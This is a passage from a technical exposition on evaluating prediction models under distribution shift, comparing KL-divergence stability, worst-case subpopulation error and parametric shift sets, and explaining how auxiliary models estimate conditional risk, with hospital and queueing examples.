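A divergence of 0.51 is easier to understand as a group growing from a tenth of the population to half, or as part of the population leaving. If only a fraction α of the population remains, each remaining value of Z becomes 1/α times as common, and the divergence is −log α. Since exp(−0.51) is 0.6, a stability of 0.51 corresponds to a shift in which 40% of the population leaves. Any subpopulation defined by Z that contains more than 60% of people therefore has an error rate below the threshold. This guarantee is cautious, since for model C only subpopulations of 20% or less can reach an error rate of 30%.

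If we draw m people at random from today's population and average their conditional risks, the chance that the average reaches y is at most exp(−m·I_y). For large m the chance shrinks at about that rate, so probabilists call I_y a large-deviations rate. For model C and ten people, the bound is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and the exact chance that at least five of the ten come from the bad group is 0.16%. These probabilities describe how surprising the worst population would be as an accident of sampling, not how likely the population is to change, since a new care home doesn't pick its residents at random from the hospital's present patients.

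Past changes in the distribution of Z are the best guide to whether a shift of that size is likely. If model C's bad group grew from 10% to 12% of patients last year, the divergence was 0.002, about 1/240 of the stability. At two percentage points a year, however, the group would reach 50% in twenty years, not 240, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed under a steady drift. The analyst should therefore compare the stability with the change over a period as long as the model's planned use.

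Spini does this across states, using an experiment in which Oregon offered health insurance by lottery. Census data give the age, sex, race, education and urban share of other states' populations, but the experiment's measure of health is not available for those states. The KL divergence between the experiment's population and another state's is the sum of the divergence in the census covariates and the average divergence in health given those covariates. Spini computes the census term for each state and assumes in turn that the health term is zero, a fifth of the census term, or equal to it. If the total for a state is below the stability, the experiment's conclusion also holds in that state.

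A shift larger than the stability may be harmless, or may even reduce the error, if it favours easy cases. When Z contains many covariates, the divergence between two years may be large merely because many of them changed in ways that don't affect the model's error. If the new distribution of Z is available, the analyst can average R(Z) over that distribution instead of comparing the divergence with the stability.

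### Inspecting the worst shift

The calculation also yields the worst population, since each held-out case simply gets a weight proportional to exp(λ*R(Z)). Models A and B from the earlier age example both had a test error of 10%. At a threshold of 12%, their worst age mixes are:

| Age group | Share today | Worst mix, model A | Worst mix, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 26% | 44% |
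| 40 to 64 | 40% | 29% | 39% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 45% | 17% |
| **Stability** | | **0.42** | **0.023** |

The older group's share might rise to 17% within a few years, but it would reach 45% only if the hospital changed what it does.

When Z contains many covariates, Spini suggests comparing each one's average in the original and reweighted data, much as clinical trial reports compare the treatment and control groups. A table of averages can miss odd combinations of values, so the most heavily weighted cases are worth checking too. Even if those cases would never occur together in practice, the stability is still a valid lower limit, because any other shift that raises the error as much has at least as large a divergence.

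### Origins, and the s-value

Donsker and Varadhan published the formula in 1976, in work on the long-run behaviour of random processes, long before it was used for prediction models.

Engineers later used the same tilt to study the failure of industrial systems. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a simulation that helps an electricity company decide how high to build a dyke when inputs such as the river's flow rate are uncertain. The method moves the mean of one input to a new value while changing the input's distribution as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. It then recalculates the probability of failure by reweighting existing simulations. *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) brought the method to machine learning.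 The 2018 version reweights a test set so that, for example, the average age is five years higher, and tracks the error rate. Because the method only reweights real cases, it doesn't create implausible ones, as changing a single input by hand can.

Namkoong and colleagues (*Operations Research*, 2026) credit both groups with proposing the stability measure. Both groups use the same mathematics as stability, but their main applications fix a shift in an input and observe the loss, whereas stability fixes the loss and finds the smallest shift that produces it. The theorem of Bachoc and colleagues covers both uses because it lets the analyst set the average of any function of the inputs, the outcome and the prediction, including the loss.

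Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value, used in the earlier example of Anscombe's quartet, is exp(−D), where D is the smallest divergence that brings a statistical parameter to zero. Higher values mean less stability. If the parameter is the margin y − E[ℓ], the amount by which the average loss falls short of the threshold, and only Z may shift, then the s-value is exp(−I_y). For a parameter that isn't an average, such as a regression slope, the search for D may not reduce to an easy problem, and a computer may find only a local optimum.

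Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest from experience that an s-value above 0.6 signals instability, though they add that the cut-off should depend on the shifts one expects. An s-value of 0.6 is a stability of 0.51, the same as model C's at a threshold of 30%. But their rule of thumb is for statistical findings, and there is no special reason to apply it to a hospital's error rate. They also cite Devaux and Egami, who compiled reference values from real surveys. Reference values like these are a better basis for a cut-off than a universal number.

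### Why fix the loss and not the shift?

One could instead fix the size of the shift and find the worst average loss within it. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can't reason well about the size of a distribution shift, and that choosing a plausible size is a long-standing open problem. Engineers do have views on how much lost money or accuracy they can tolerate. Namkoong and colleagues compare finding the smallest shift that exceeds such a limit to the debate over smoking, in which researchers asked how strong an unrecorded cause of lung cancer would have to be to explain away the link between smoking and the disease. The cause would have had to be implausibly strong, so the finding was credible even though nobody could rule out such a cause.

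They also report that in the queueing problem, measures that fix the size of the shift ranked the rules differently depending on the size chosen, while stability ranked them the same way at all thresholds from 3,000 to 4,000. This is weaker evidence for stability than it seems, because its ranking also reverses outside the plotted range. At a threshold of 1,900, the index rule has a stability of zero because its average cost already exceeds the threshold, while the neural network's stability is positive. When both measures use KL divergence, they describe the same curve with the axes exchanged, so a reversal in one also appears in the other. The advantage of fixing the loss is instead that a manager can say which part of the curve matters.

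Another objection is to the choice of KL divergence, which Namkoong and colleagues concede is "somewhat arbitrary". They derive similar formulas for other distance measures. They conjecture that the choice matters less for stability than for methods that let the whole data distribution shift, because stability involves only one quantity, the risk. They leave a proper comparison to future work.

For small degradations, the choice of divergence has little effect on how models rank, because the usual smooth alternatives to KL divergence all give a multiple of (y − m)²/Var R(Z). For larger degradations, the choice can matter even with a single quantity. The chi-squared divergence, a common alternative, is the average under P of (q/p − 1)². At a threshold of 25%, model C is more stable than model D under chi-squared divergence (0.84 against 0.62) but less stable under KL divergence (0.27 against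 0.35).

Spini gives some reasons to prefer KL divergence. It doesn't change if the analyst records age in months or takes the logarithm of income, whereas Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move, generally do. But the chi-squared divergence is also unaffected by such changes. Spini's other reasons are that KL divergence yields a simple formula, splits exactly into parts, and is related to the number of cases needed to detect a shift. These properties make it convenient, but they don't show that real populations change in the way it measures. If two models are close, an analyst can repeat the calculation with another divergence and check whether the ranking changes.

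### Allowing the values themselves to change

Reweighting cannot represent a faulty blood-pressure monitor or a typing error, which change the values in a record. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, extend stability to cover such corruption with optimal transport, a theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each record v₀ starts with a weight of 1. Changing the record to v and its weight to w costs

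θ₁ · w · d(v, v₀) + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1),

where d is the squared distance between the old and new covariates, and is infinite if the outcome changes. The numbers θ₁ and θ₂ set the price of corrupting values and of reweighting. Stability is then the lowest average cost of raising the weighted average loss to y, with the weights still averaging 1.

The search again reduces to one number, h:

max over h ≥ 0 of { hy − θ₂ log E_P[exp(ℓ_h(v₀)/θ₂)] }, where ℓ_h(v₀) = max over v of { hℓ(v) − θ₁d(v, v₀) }.

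Each record now requires an inner search for the most damaging corruption. If θ₁ is infinite, the penalty rules out any corruption, so ℓ_h(v₀) is just hℓ(v₀), and substituting λ = h/θ₂ gives θ₂ times the joint stability. With 0-1 loss and a finite θ₁, a record that the model classifies correctly by a narrow margin counts almost as an error, because a small change in its covariates would cause the model to misclassify it.

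In a simulation with 200 points in two classes, Blanchet and colleagues raised the average loss of a logistic regression from 0.1 to 0.5. With reweighting alone, most of the weight went to a few points near the boundary between the classes. With corruption alone, many points moved a long way. When both were allowed and penalized equally, the changes were more moderate. They also compared small neural networks that predict income in California. Networks trained on perturbed inputs were the most stable when corruption had a low penalty, and those trained to emphasize high-loss cases were the most stable when reweighting had a low penalty. Both methods train a network against the same kind of change that the measure applies, so these results confirm that the measure responds as intended, but not that it predicts performance in a new place.

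The measure can also restrict corruption to one covariate, but this differs from letting that covariate shift in the earlier sense. When the share of older patients grows, the mix of other illnesses and outcomes changes too. When the optimal-transport version changes the age in a record, it keeps the rest of the record fixed, including the outcome, which suits a recording error but not a patient who really is older. The added flexibility also makes the result depend on θ₁, θ₂ and the units of each covariate, so an analyst who expects only the mix of cases to change has little reason to use this version.

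## Worst-case error over subpopulations of a given size

A hospital may not be able to name an intolerable error rate, but it may know that a model has to work for any group that makes up a fifth of its patients. The analyst can then fix the size of the group and look for the highest error. Li and colleagues define the worst-case subpopulation error as

W_α = sup { E_Q[R(Z)] : P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α }.

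The equation inside the braces splits today's population into two parts. Q is the distribution of Z in the part under study, which makes up a share a of the whole, and Q′ is the distribution among everyone else. ("Sup", the supremum, generalizes the maximum, as "inf" generalizes the minimum.) Nobody has to list the groups in advance. For example, the part under study could consist of all the older smokers and half of the older non-smokers.

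### The average over the worst share

A subpopulation cannot contain more seventy-year-olds than the full population, so a·q(z) ≤ p(z), and therefore q(z) ≤ p(z)/α. Conversely, if q(z) ≤ p(z)/α for every z, then (P − αQ)/(1 − α) has no negative shares and can serve as Q′. The definition therefore allows every shift in which no value of Z becomes more than 1/α times as common as it is now. With α = 0.2, for example, a group's share can grow at most fivefold.

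The average risk is as high as this cap allows when Q gives full weight to the highest-risk cases, then to the next highest, until the weights add up to 1. Q then consists of the worst share α of the population, so W_α is the average conditional risk in that share. In finance, the same average taken over losses is called the conditional value-at-risk.

Li and colleagues compute it from a dual formula, which replaces the search over populations with a search over a single number η:

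W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E_P[(R(Z) − η)₊] },

where (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof is short.

1. For any η, E_Q[R(Z)] = η + E_Q[R(Z) − η] ≤ η + E_Q[(R(Z) − η)₊], because replacing negative terms with zero cannot lower an average.
2. Since q(z) ≤ p(z)/α, the last term is at most (1/α) · E_P[(R(Z) − η)₊]. So the expression in braces is an upper limit for every allowed Q, whatever η is.
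3. Now let η be the (1 − α)-quantile of R(Z), the cut-off between the worst share α and the rest, and let Q be that worst share. Q contains no case with a risk below η, so step 1 holds with equality. It gives full weight to every case above η, so step 2 does too.

Model C, from the earlier two-group example, has an error rate of 50% in a tenth of the population and 10% elsewhere. Its worst fifth contains the whole bad group and an equal number of other people, so W_0.2 is 0.3. With η = 0.1, the formula gives the same value, 0.1 + 5 · 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.3. Because everyone outside the bad group is tied at the cut-off, a program that averaged over all cases at or above it would include the whole population and return 0.14 instead of 0.3.

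The average is over conditional risks, not individual losses. If Z included the outcome, the worst fifth would contain all of model C's mistakes (14% of people) plus a few correct predictions, so its error rate would be 70%. As with joint stability, any other classifier with the same test error would have the same worst-case error.

### The certificate α*

An analyst who does have a threshold y can ask how small a group the model still serves acceptably. Li and colleagues define

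α* = inf { α : W_α ≤ y }

and call it a certificate of robustness. Since W_α never rises as α grows, a computer can find α* by bisection. For model C, W_α is 0.1 + 0.04/α at any share above 10%, so with a threshold of 30% α* is 20%. Every subpopulation defined by Z that contains at least a fifth of people has an error rate of 30% or less.

A small α* is good, unlike a small stability. If α* is 60%, the model can fail a majority of the population. If no value of Z has a conditional risk above the threshold, α* is zero. If the test error itself is above the threshold, no share qualifies.

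Stability and α* both describe the smallest shift that reaches a given loss, but they measure its size differently. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that fixing α amounts to limiting the divergence

D_∞(Q‖P) = log( the largest factor by which any event becomes more common ).

On this scale, the smallest shift that takes the average loss to y has size −log α*. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the growth factor over the new population, while D_∞ uses only the largest growth factor.

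The two can rank models in opposite orders. Model D, introduced earlier, has no errors in half the population and a 28% error rate in the other half, which gives it the same test error as model C. At a threshold of 25%:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Growth needed in the worse group | 10% to 37.5% | 50% to 89% |
| Growth factor | 3.75 | 1.79 |
| α* | 27% | 56% |
| Stability | 0.27 | 0.35 |

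Model C is more robust by α*, because its bad group has to nearly quadruple, but model D is more robust by stability, because raising its bad group's share from a half to nine tenths takes a larger KL divergence. One reason to prefer the KL ranking for a hospital near a new care home is that a small group of its patients might multiply while the rest stay much the same.

### Choosing the share

Li and colleagues suggest choosing α based on the robustness the application needs and the amount of data available for the chosen Z. Sometimes a policy determines α, for example by requiring good performance on any fifth of the population. Otherwise, they base α on the size of a proxy group. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over in the warfarin data, they set α to 5%, the share of patients in the smallest such racial group. This is stricter than checking that group alone because it covers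 every other subpopulation of the same size, including those that doctors would not recognize as groups.

Another way to choose α is to use the cap on growth. If no kind of patient is likely to become more than three times as common, α can be a third. Subbaswamy and colleagues chose α in a similar way, using the make-up of the worst subpopulation. In their sepsis data, doctors at one hospital ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients, and doctors at another for 23%. The researchers lowered α until 23% of the worst subpopulation had received the test, which happened at α = 0.39.

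Sample size limits how small a subpopulation can be evaluated reliably. With 10,000 held-out cases, the worst 5% contains only 500. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the variance of their estimate grows like 1/α², and that an auxiliary model may smooth over small pockets of high loss and so underestimate the worst-case loss.

Li and colleagues also consider weighted averages of W_α over several shares, so the analyst doesn't have to choose just one. With half the weight on α = 0.2 and half on the whole population, the average for model C is 22%. Li and colleagues show that such averages are the building blocks of coherent risk measures, a large class that includes the worst-case error within a fixed KL divergence.

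### Holding some variables fixed

In the scheme described earlier for changes in medical practice, the distribution of some variables H stays fixed, and only the distribution of Z given H may change. Subbaswamy and colleagues adapt the worst-case error to this scheme with a selection function h(Z, H), the fraction of each kind of case that enters the subpopulation. They require this fraction to average to the subpopulation's overall share, α, at every value of H, so E_P[h(Z, H) | H] = α. (Their paper writes the share as 1 − α.) The subpopulation then includes the same fraction of sepsis patients over 80 as of healthy thirty-year-olds, so the distribution of H does not change.

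In effect, the analyst takes the worst share α within each value of H and averages the results. The cut-off now depends on H:

worst-case error = E_P[ η(H) + (1/α) · (R(Z, H) − η(H))₊ ],

where η(H) is the (1 − α)-quantile of the conditional risk among cases with that value of H. Instead of one number, the analyst has to estimate a function, by quantile regression. That is a harder problem when H contains many variables.

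In the earlier example with age and smoking, four groups of equal size had error rates of 5% (young non-smokers), 15% (young smokers), 10% (old non-smokers) and 30% (old smokers). If age and smoking may both shift, the worst quarter of the population is the old smokers, with an error rate of 30%. If the age mix is fixed, the worst quarter contains half of the smokers in each age group, and its error rate is 22.5%. The cut-off is then 15% for the young and 30% for the old. Fixing variables can never raise the worst-case error, because it only rules out some subpopulations.

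### Bounded changes in a named practice

Even with some variables fixed, the worst subpopulation can be unrealistic. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, simulate a hospital where half the patients are ill, and doctors order a test for 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. They hold disease status fixed and look for the worst 20% of patients. Since 27% of healthy patients were tested and 27% of ill patients were not, this 20% can consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested ill ones. The worst subpopulation therefore represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones. The same happens at any share below 27%.

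They propose that the analyst instead name the mechanism that may change, here the doctors' rule for ordering tests, and describe the change with a few parameters. If a type of patient is currently tested with probability π, the log-odds of a test are log(π/(1 − π)). The analyst adds δ₀ to the log-odds for healthy patients and δ₁ for ill ones, and limits the length of the vector δ = (δ₀, δ₁) to at most r. Adding 2 to both would raise testing from 27% to 73% among the healthy and from 73% to 95% among the ill. Several mechanisms can shift at once, such as the age mix and the testing rule.

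For a given δ, one can compute the new average loss by reweighting the present records. Finding the worst δ this way is difficult, because some weights become very large and the loss can have several local peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near present practice by a quadratic:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀGδ,

where g contains the slopes and G the curvatures at δ = 0. Suppose the same δ applies to all patients, O is 1 for a tested patient and 0 otherwise, and π(H) is the present probability of a test. Then

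g = E_P[cov(ℓ, O | H)] and G = E_P[cov(ℓ, (O − π(H))² | H)].

Both are averages over the current data, so no reweighting is necessary. The slope is positive if the model does worse overall on tested patients than on similar untested ones. Maximizing a quadratic within a given radius is a standard problem, called the trust-region problem, and fast algorithms solve it even when the surface has several peaks.

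The approximation is meant for small shifts. Suppose there is only one type of patient, doctors test half of them, and the model's error rate is 30% with the test and 10% without. The current error rate is then 20%, the slope is 0.05 and the curvature is zero. For δ = 1, the approximation gives 25% and the exact answer is 24.6%. For δ = 2, it gives 30% and the exact answer is 27.6%. For δ = 3, it gives 35%, which is impossible because the error rate would be only 30% even if every patient were tested.

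Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier they trained to predict gender from artificial images of faces, whose attributes, such as baldness, they could control. The shifts had 31 parameters and a radius of 2. Over 100 simulated validation sets, the shifts found with the quadratic approximation lowered accuracy from 91.2% by an average of 3.8 percentage points. A direct search over reweighted losses took 2.14 seconds instead of 0.01, and its shifts lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. The direct search also fit noise in the weights, so its estimates of accuracy under those shifts averaged 82.1%, when the true figure was 88.9%. The quadratic approximation's estimates averaged 86.3%, against a true 87.4%.

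An analyst can read the resulting shift and judge it. For example, one typical shift raised the proportion of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9%. But the method needs more knowledge at the start. The analyst must observe the variables that shift, know what each one depends on, and assume that everything else depends on them as before. Each shifting variable's distribution, given what it depends on, must also belong to an exponential family. This doesn't restrict categorical variables, but it does restrict continuous ones, which the analyst might have to treat as normally distributed. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts miss an important real change, the worst case will be too optimistic.

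The analyst still has to choose the radius r, but log-odds are easier to relate to experience than a KL divergence. For example, the testing rates at the two hospitals in the sepsis study, 11% and 23%, differ by 0.88 in log-odds.

### Stability and worst-case error are inverse functions

If the analyst fixes the size of the shift by KL divergence instead of by a share, the worst-case error is

V_ρ = sup { E_Q[R(Z)] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ },

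where ρ is the radius. As noted earlier, this is the stability curve with its axes exchanged, and a short argument shows why. If the stability I_y is at most ρ, then some population within the radius has an average loss of y, so V_ρ ≥ y. If I_y is greater than ρ, no population within the radius has an average loss that high, so V_ρ < y. Between the test error and the highest conditional risk, both quantities rise continuously, and so

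V_ρ = y exactly when I_y = ρ.

Model C has a stability of 0.51 at a threshold of 30%, so its worst-case error at a radius of 0.51 is 30%.

Two models' curves therefore cross at the same point in both plots. Models C and D have the same stability, 0.077, at a threshold of 19.4%, so they also have the same worst-case error, 19.4%, at a radius of 0.077. Below that point model C does better on both measures, and above it model D does. If the models' ranking reverses in one plot but not the other, the plots cover different parts of the curves. W_α and α* are related in the same way.

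### The queueing experiment

In a queueing experiment, Namkoong and colleagues compared stability with conditional value-at-risk and with worst-case cost within a KL radius. They concluded that stability distinguished the three scheduling rules better. The inverse relation shows where the stability ranking in this experiment reverses.

The simulations had one server handling three types of job. A job's cost was the square of the time it spent in the system, multiplied by 1, 3 or 6 depending on the job's type. There were 100,000 simulations for each rule.

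At a radius of zero, the worst-case cost is the average cost, which is lower for the neural network than for the index rule. According to the stabilities in the earlier table, the neural network's worst-case cost reaches 3,721 at a radius of 0.157 and the index rule's only at 0.212, so the index rule has the lower cost at 0.157. The two worst-case curves must therefore cross at some radius below 0.157. The stability curves must cross at the same radius, at a cost threshold between 1,929, the index rule's average cost, and 3,000, where the stability plot begins with the index rule already ahead. The plot of worst-case cost covers radii from 0.001 to 1, which includes nearly every radius at which the crossing could occur.

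The comparison with conditional value-at-risk is less direct, because a population share and a KL divergence measure shifts differently. Here too, the plots cover different ranges. The cost axis for conditional value-at-risk reaches 8,000, twice the highest threshold in the stability plot. A fair test would plot α* at the same thresholds as stability.

The claim that stability separates the rules better is also hard to assess, because a gap in divergence and a gap in cost have different units. The relevant quantity is each gap relative to its statistical error. When two rules are close, converting from one measure to the other multiplies the gap and its error by about the same factor, so neither measure has much of an advantage.

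The gap between the index rule and the neural network changed between versions of the paper. In the December 2022 version, Namkoong and colleagues gave stabilities of 0.236 for the index rule, 0.225 for the neural network and 0.108 for first come, first served, at the same threshold of 3,721. In the 2024 version, the index rule's lead is five times as large and the stability of first come, first served is about a third of what it was, although no average cost differs by more than 1.5% between the versions. The order of the three rules stayed the same.

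### Which measure suits which question

The choice depends mainly on what the analyst can state in advance.

| What the analyst can state | Measure | Result for model C |
|---|---|---|
| The new distribution of Z | Average of R(Z) over it | 18% if the bad group grows to a fifth |
| The highest tolerable error | Stability | 0.51 at a threshold of 30% |
| The highest tolerable error, when the answer should be a share of people | α* | 20% at a threshold of 30% |
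| The smallest group that the model must serve well | W_α | 30% at a share of 20% |
| A plausible size of shift, from past changes in Z | V_ρ | 30% at a radius of 0.51 |
| Which practice may change, and roughly how far | Parametric shift | Depends on the practice |

W_α and α* also describe how well the model works today, because the subpopulations they cover already exist among current patients. A high W_α means that the model predicts poorly for some of those patients now, even if the population never changes. Li and colleagues connect this to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how the worst-off group fares. A share of the population is the natural unit for that purpose, and it is easier to explain to the patients concerned than a KL divergence.

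W_α may be too pessimistic as a forecast of next year's performance. Li and colleagues concede that it can be overly conservative when some values of Z are naturally close to one another, because the worst fifth may include kinds of patient that would never become more common together. Stability has the same weakness. An analyst can avoid it by using a parametric shift if they know which practice is likely to change, or by including fewer covariates in Z if only the age mix is likely to change.

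## Estimating the conditional risk with an auxiliary model

All of these measures require the conditional risk R(Z), which no dataset contains. A held-out record gives only the loss for a single case. If the model misdiagnoses a seventy-year-old smoker, the loss is 1, whether the error rate among such patients is 5% or 50%. Using the raw losses in place of R(Z) in the stability formula gives the joint stability. For model C, whose error rate is 50% in a tenth of the population and 10% elsewhere, the joint stability at a threshold of 30% is 0.085, while the stability is 0.51. The analyst therefore fits an auxiliary model h that predicts the loss from Z, and uses h(Z) in place of R(Z).

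### Regressing the loss on Z

Write L for the loss ℓ(f(X), Y). For any function h,

E[(L − h(Z))²] = E[(L − R(Z))²] + E[(R(Z) − h(Z))²].

The cross term vanishes because L − R(Z) has mean zero at every value of Z. The first term on the right is noise that does not depend on h, so the squared error is lowest when h equals R. An auxiliary model with a lower expected squared error than another is therefore closer to R on average, even though nobody observes R.

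In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the problem as ordinary regression. Li and colleagues point out that any machine learning method can be used, with cross-validation to tune it. The choice of squared error matters because minimizing absolute error would target the median loss, which for 0-1 loss is zero wherever the error rate is below one half.

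A good auxiliary model can appear to fit the losses poorly. For model C, predicting 14% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.120, and predicting R(Z) exactly gives 0.106, so even a perfect auxiliary model explains only 12% of the variance in the losses.

The auxiliary model's only input should be Z. If the analyst also gives it the prediction f(X), or other covariates that help predict the loss, it estimates the risk conditional on those variables as well, and the result measures stability to shifts in a larger set of variables than Z.

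### The four-way split

Namkoong and colleagues split their health survey data at random into parts of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and use each for one step.

1. Train the prediction model f on the 80%.
2. Calibrate f on the 10%, by adjusting its predicted probabilities with a constant so that they better match how often the outcome occurs.
3. Compute the calibrated model's loss for each case in the first 5%, and fit a random forest classifier that predicts this loss from Z.
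4. Compute h(Z) for each case in the last 5%, and find the maximum over λ of λy − log[(1/n) Σ exp(λh(zᵢ))].

The analyst needs the forest's estimated probability of an error in step 4, not its yes-or-no prediction.

Each split prevents a different mistake. A random forest can fit its own training cases almost perfectly, so an auxiliary model fitted to losses on the 80% would predict that f is hardly ever wrong. The predicted probabilities are also too extreme on the training cases, so calibrating on those cases would not correct the probabilities for other cases. Steps 3 and 4 need separate cases because the auxiliary forest's predictions for the cases it was fitted to are too close to their recorded zeros and ones, which pushes the estimate toward the joint stability. Separating steps 2 and 3 matters least. A single constant can hardly overfit, so an analyst short of data could probably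 use the same cases for both.

The small parts make the estimates imprecise. With 10,000 cases in all, the last part has 500, of which about 50 belong to model C's bad group, give or take 13. That variation alone moves the estimated stability between about 0.41 and 0.65, even if h equals R exactly. The 500 cases in step 3 contain about 70 errors, and the forest has to estimate the error rate for every combination of perhaps a dozen variables from these.

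Step 4 uses only Z, so an analyst can easily add records without outcomes to the last part of the data. However, the debiased estimate, which corrects for errors in h, needs outcomes there. If a vendor supplies f already trained, the analyst doesn't need to use 80% of the local data for step 1.

Li et al. and Subbaswamy et al. make better use of the data by cross-fitting. They take f as fixed and divide the evaluation data into K folds. For each fold, they fit h on the other folds and apply it to the held-out fold, then average the K results. Every case is used both to fit h and to compute the measure, but no case's prediction comes from a model fitted to its own loss.

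### Which way the errors push the result

An auxiliary model's risk estimates for different groups can be too similar or too different. By Jensen's inequality, these two errors bias the estimate of stability in opposite directions.

If h merges groups, so that h(Z) is the average of R(Z) within each merged group, the effect is the same as leaving variables out of Z. By the earlier proof, the estimated stability can then be too high but not too low. The same is true if h pulls every risk toward the mean m, so that h = m + t(R − m) for some t between 0 and 1. Because the exponential is convex, exp(λh) ≤ t·exp(λR) + (1 − t)·exp(λm). Taking expectations and using exp(λm) ≤ E[exp(λR)] gives E[exp(λh)] ≤ E[exp(λR)].

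If h fits noise, so that h = R + e, where e averages zero at each value of R, then the average of exp(λh) at a given value of R is at least exp(λR). This makes E[exp(λh)] too large and the estimated stability too low.

The table applies several faulty auxiliary models to model C. The squared error is the expected value on new cases.

| Auxiliary model | Predicted risks | Squared error | Stability at 30% |
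|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50%, 10% | 0.106 | 0.51 |
| Halves the spread of the risks | 32%, 12% | 0.110 | 1.76 |
| Merges the bad group with an equal number of others | 30%, 10% | 0.114 | 1.61 |
| Adds or subtracts 10 points at random | 60%, 40%, 20%, 0% | 0.116 | 0.39 |
| Predicts the same risk for everyone | 14% | 0.120 | infinite |
| Copies the loss of one similar case | 100%, 0% | 0.212 | 0.085 |

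When the auxiliary model halves the spread, the bad group seems to have an error rate of only 32%, so it would have to grow to 90% of the population, instead of 50%, before the average reached 30%. If the auxiliary model kept less than 44% of the spread, no group would seem to reach 30%, and the stability would be infinite. Worst-case subpopulation error is biased in the opposite direction, downward, because a flattened h makes the worst groups look better. With half the spread, model C's worst fifth appears to have an error rate of 22% instead of 30%.

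Oversmoothing is the more dangerous error because it makes a fragile model look safe. It is also hard to detect from the squared error. The squared errors of the exact auxiliary model and the one that halves the spread differ by less than 0.004, and with 500 held-out cases that gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. A real auxiliary model may oversmooth a rare group while fitting noise among the common ones, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

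### Choosing and tuning the auxiliary model

Namkoong and colleagues always use a random forest, for simplicity. Some evidence suggests that this is a good default. Vasilyev and colleagues trained four kinds of prediction model on each of eight tabular datasets, then tried four kinds of auxiliary model for each of the 32 combinations: linear regression, a random forest and two neural networks. The forest had the lowest error in 23 combinations. Linear regression did best on the two datasets where a single outcome value dominates. They gave the auxiliary model 40% of each dataset, far more than 5%, and scored it by absolute error, which is lowest for predictions at the median loss. The ranking may therefore differ for the conditional risk itself.

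In a forest, the main setting is the minimum number of cases in a leaf, the group of cases whose losses a tree averages. Very small leaves fit noise, and very large ones merge groups. Cross-validated squared error gives every case equal weight, but stability depends mostly on the worst cases. Model C's bad group makes up a tenth of the population and half of the worst population at a threshold of 30%. A setting that averages this group's losses with those of other cases may raise the squared error only slightly but make the stability estimate much less accurate. If several settings have nearly the same squared error, the analyst should compute the stability under each and report the range.

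No leaf size works well for rare values of Z. A group that makes up 1% of 500 cases has five cases. If its error rate is 50%, a leaf that combines those five with 15 cases from a group with a 10% error rate will predict 20% on average. A leaf with only the five cases avoids this mixing, but it has a 19% chance of containing at most one error and so predicting 20% or less.

Li and colleagues simulated a model that fails on a rare group, the 5% of cases in which one covariate exceeds 1.645. They used that covariate as Z and gradient-boosted trees as the auxiliary model. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000 cases, the estimates approached the true worst-case loss of 0.647. But this was an easy test, because Z contained a single covariate and the share α was 30%, six times the size of the rare group.

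### Yes-or-no losses and continuous ones

A 0-1 loss carries little information because it counts narrow and confident mistakes alike as 1. Continuous losses, such as cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome), distinguish them, but a few very large losses can dominate a least-squares fit.

Different losses also measure different kinds of failure. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) note that a model that gives everyone a 50% probability has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome. An auxiliary model would predict this loss perfectly, so the stability would be infinite at any threshold above 0.25, although the predictions are useless. The loss should therefore be chosen to suit the decision that the model supports, even if another loss is easier to predict. In the health survey,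 Namkoong and colleagues found that worst-case measures of the raw cross-entropy loss ranked two models in the opposite order to the conditional error rate, though that comparison changed both the loss and the averaging over Z.

For classifiers, Vasilyev and colleagues also describe an indirect route. The analyst estimates the probability of each outcome k and computes

R(x) = Σₖ ℓ(f(x), k) · P(Y = k | X = x).

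This gives the risk for the full set of covariates, so if Z contains only some of them, the analyst must still average the risk over cases with the same Z. On a standard set of small images in ten categories, the method had a squared error of 0.97 for a weak classifier, compared with 4.07 for the best direct regression. For a stronger classifier the gap was smaller, 1.40 against 1.83. However, if the probabilities come from f itself, the calculation only returns f's own confidence, which is part of what the analyst wants to check.

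### Images and text as Z

Z can also consist of features that a neural network extracts from an image or a text. Li and colleagues, for example, turn category labels into short descriptions and pass them through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Categories with similar meanings then have similar features, so the auxiliary model can pool their losses. For images, in the experiment with the weak classifier, regressing the loss on that classifier's features gave a squared error of 4.07, compared with 10.86 for a similar network trained from scratch.

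Gollakota and colleagues distinguish features that f computes while making its prediction from features that come from another model or human experts. The second kind is safer for comparing prediction models, because if we use each model's own features, Z differs between models, and so does the set of shifts that each has to withstand.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their estimate of W_α that does not depend on the number of features or the size of the network. The error is at most 2/α times the sum of three terms:

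- the square root of the amount by which h's held-out squared error exceeds that of the best model in its class;
- the distance between that best model and R;
- a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size.

The bound explains how a very large network can still be usable, but it is too loose to serve as an error bar. Error rates range from 0 to 1, and with α = 0.2 and an excess squared error of 0.0036, the first term alone contributes 0.6 and the second term is unobservable.

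### When the auxiliary model fits one predictor better than another

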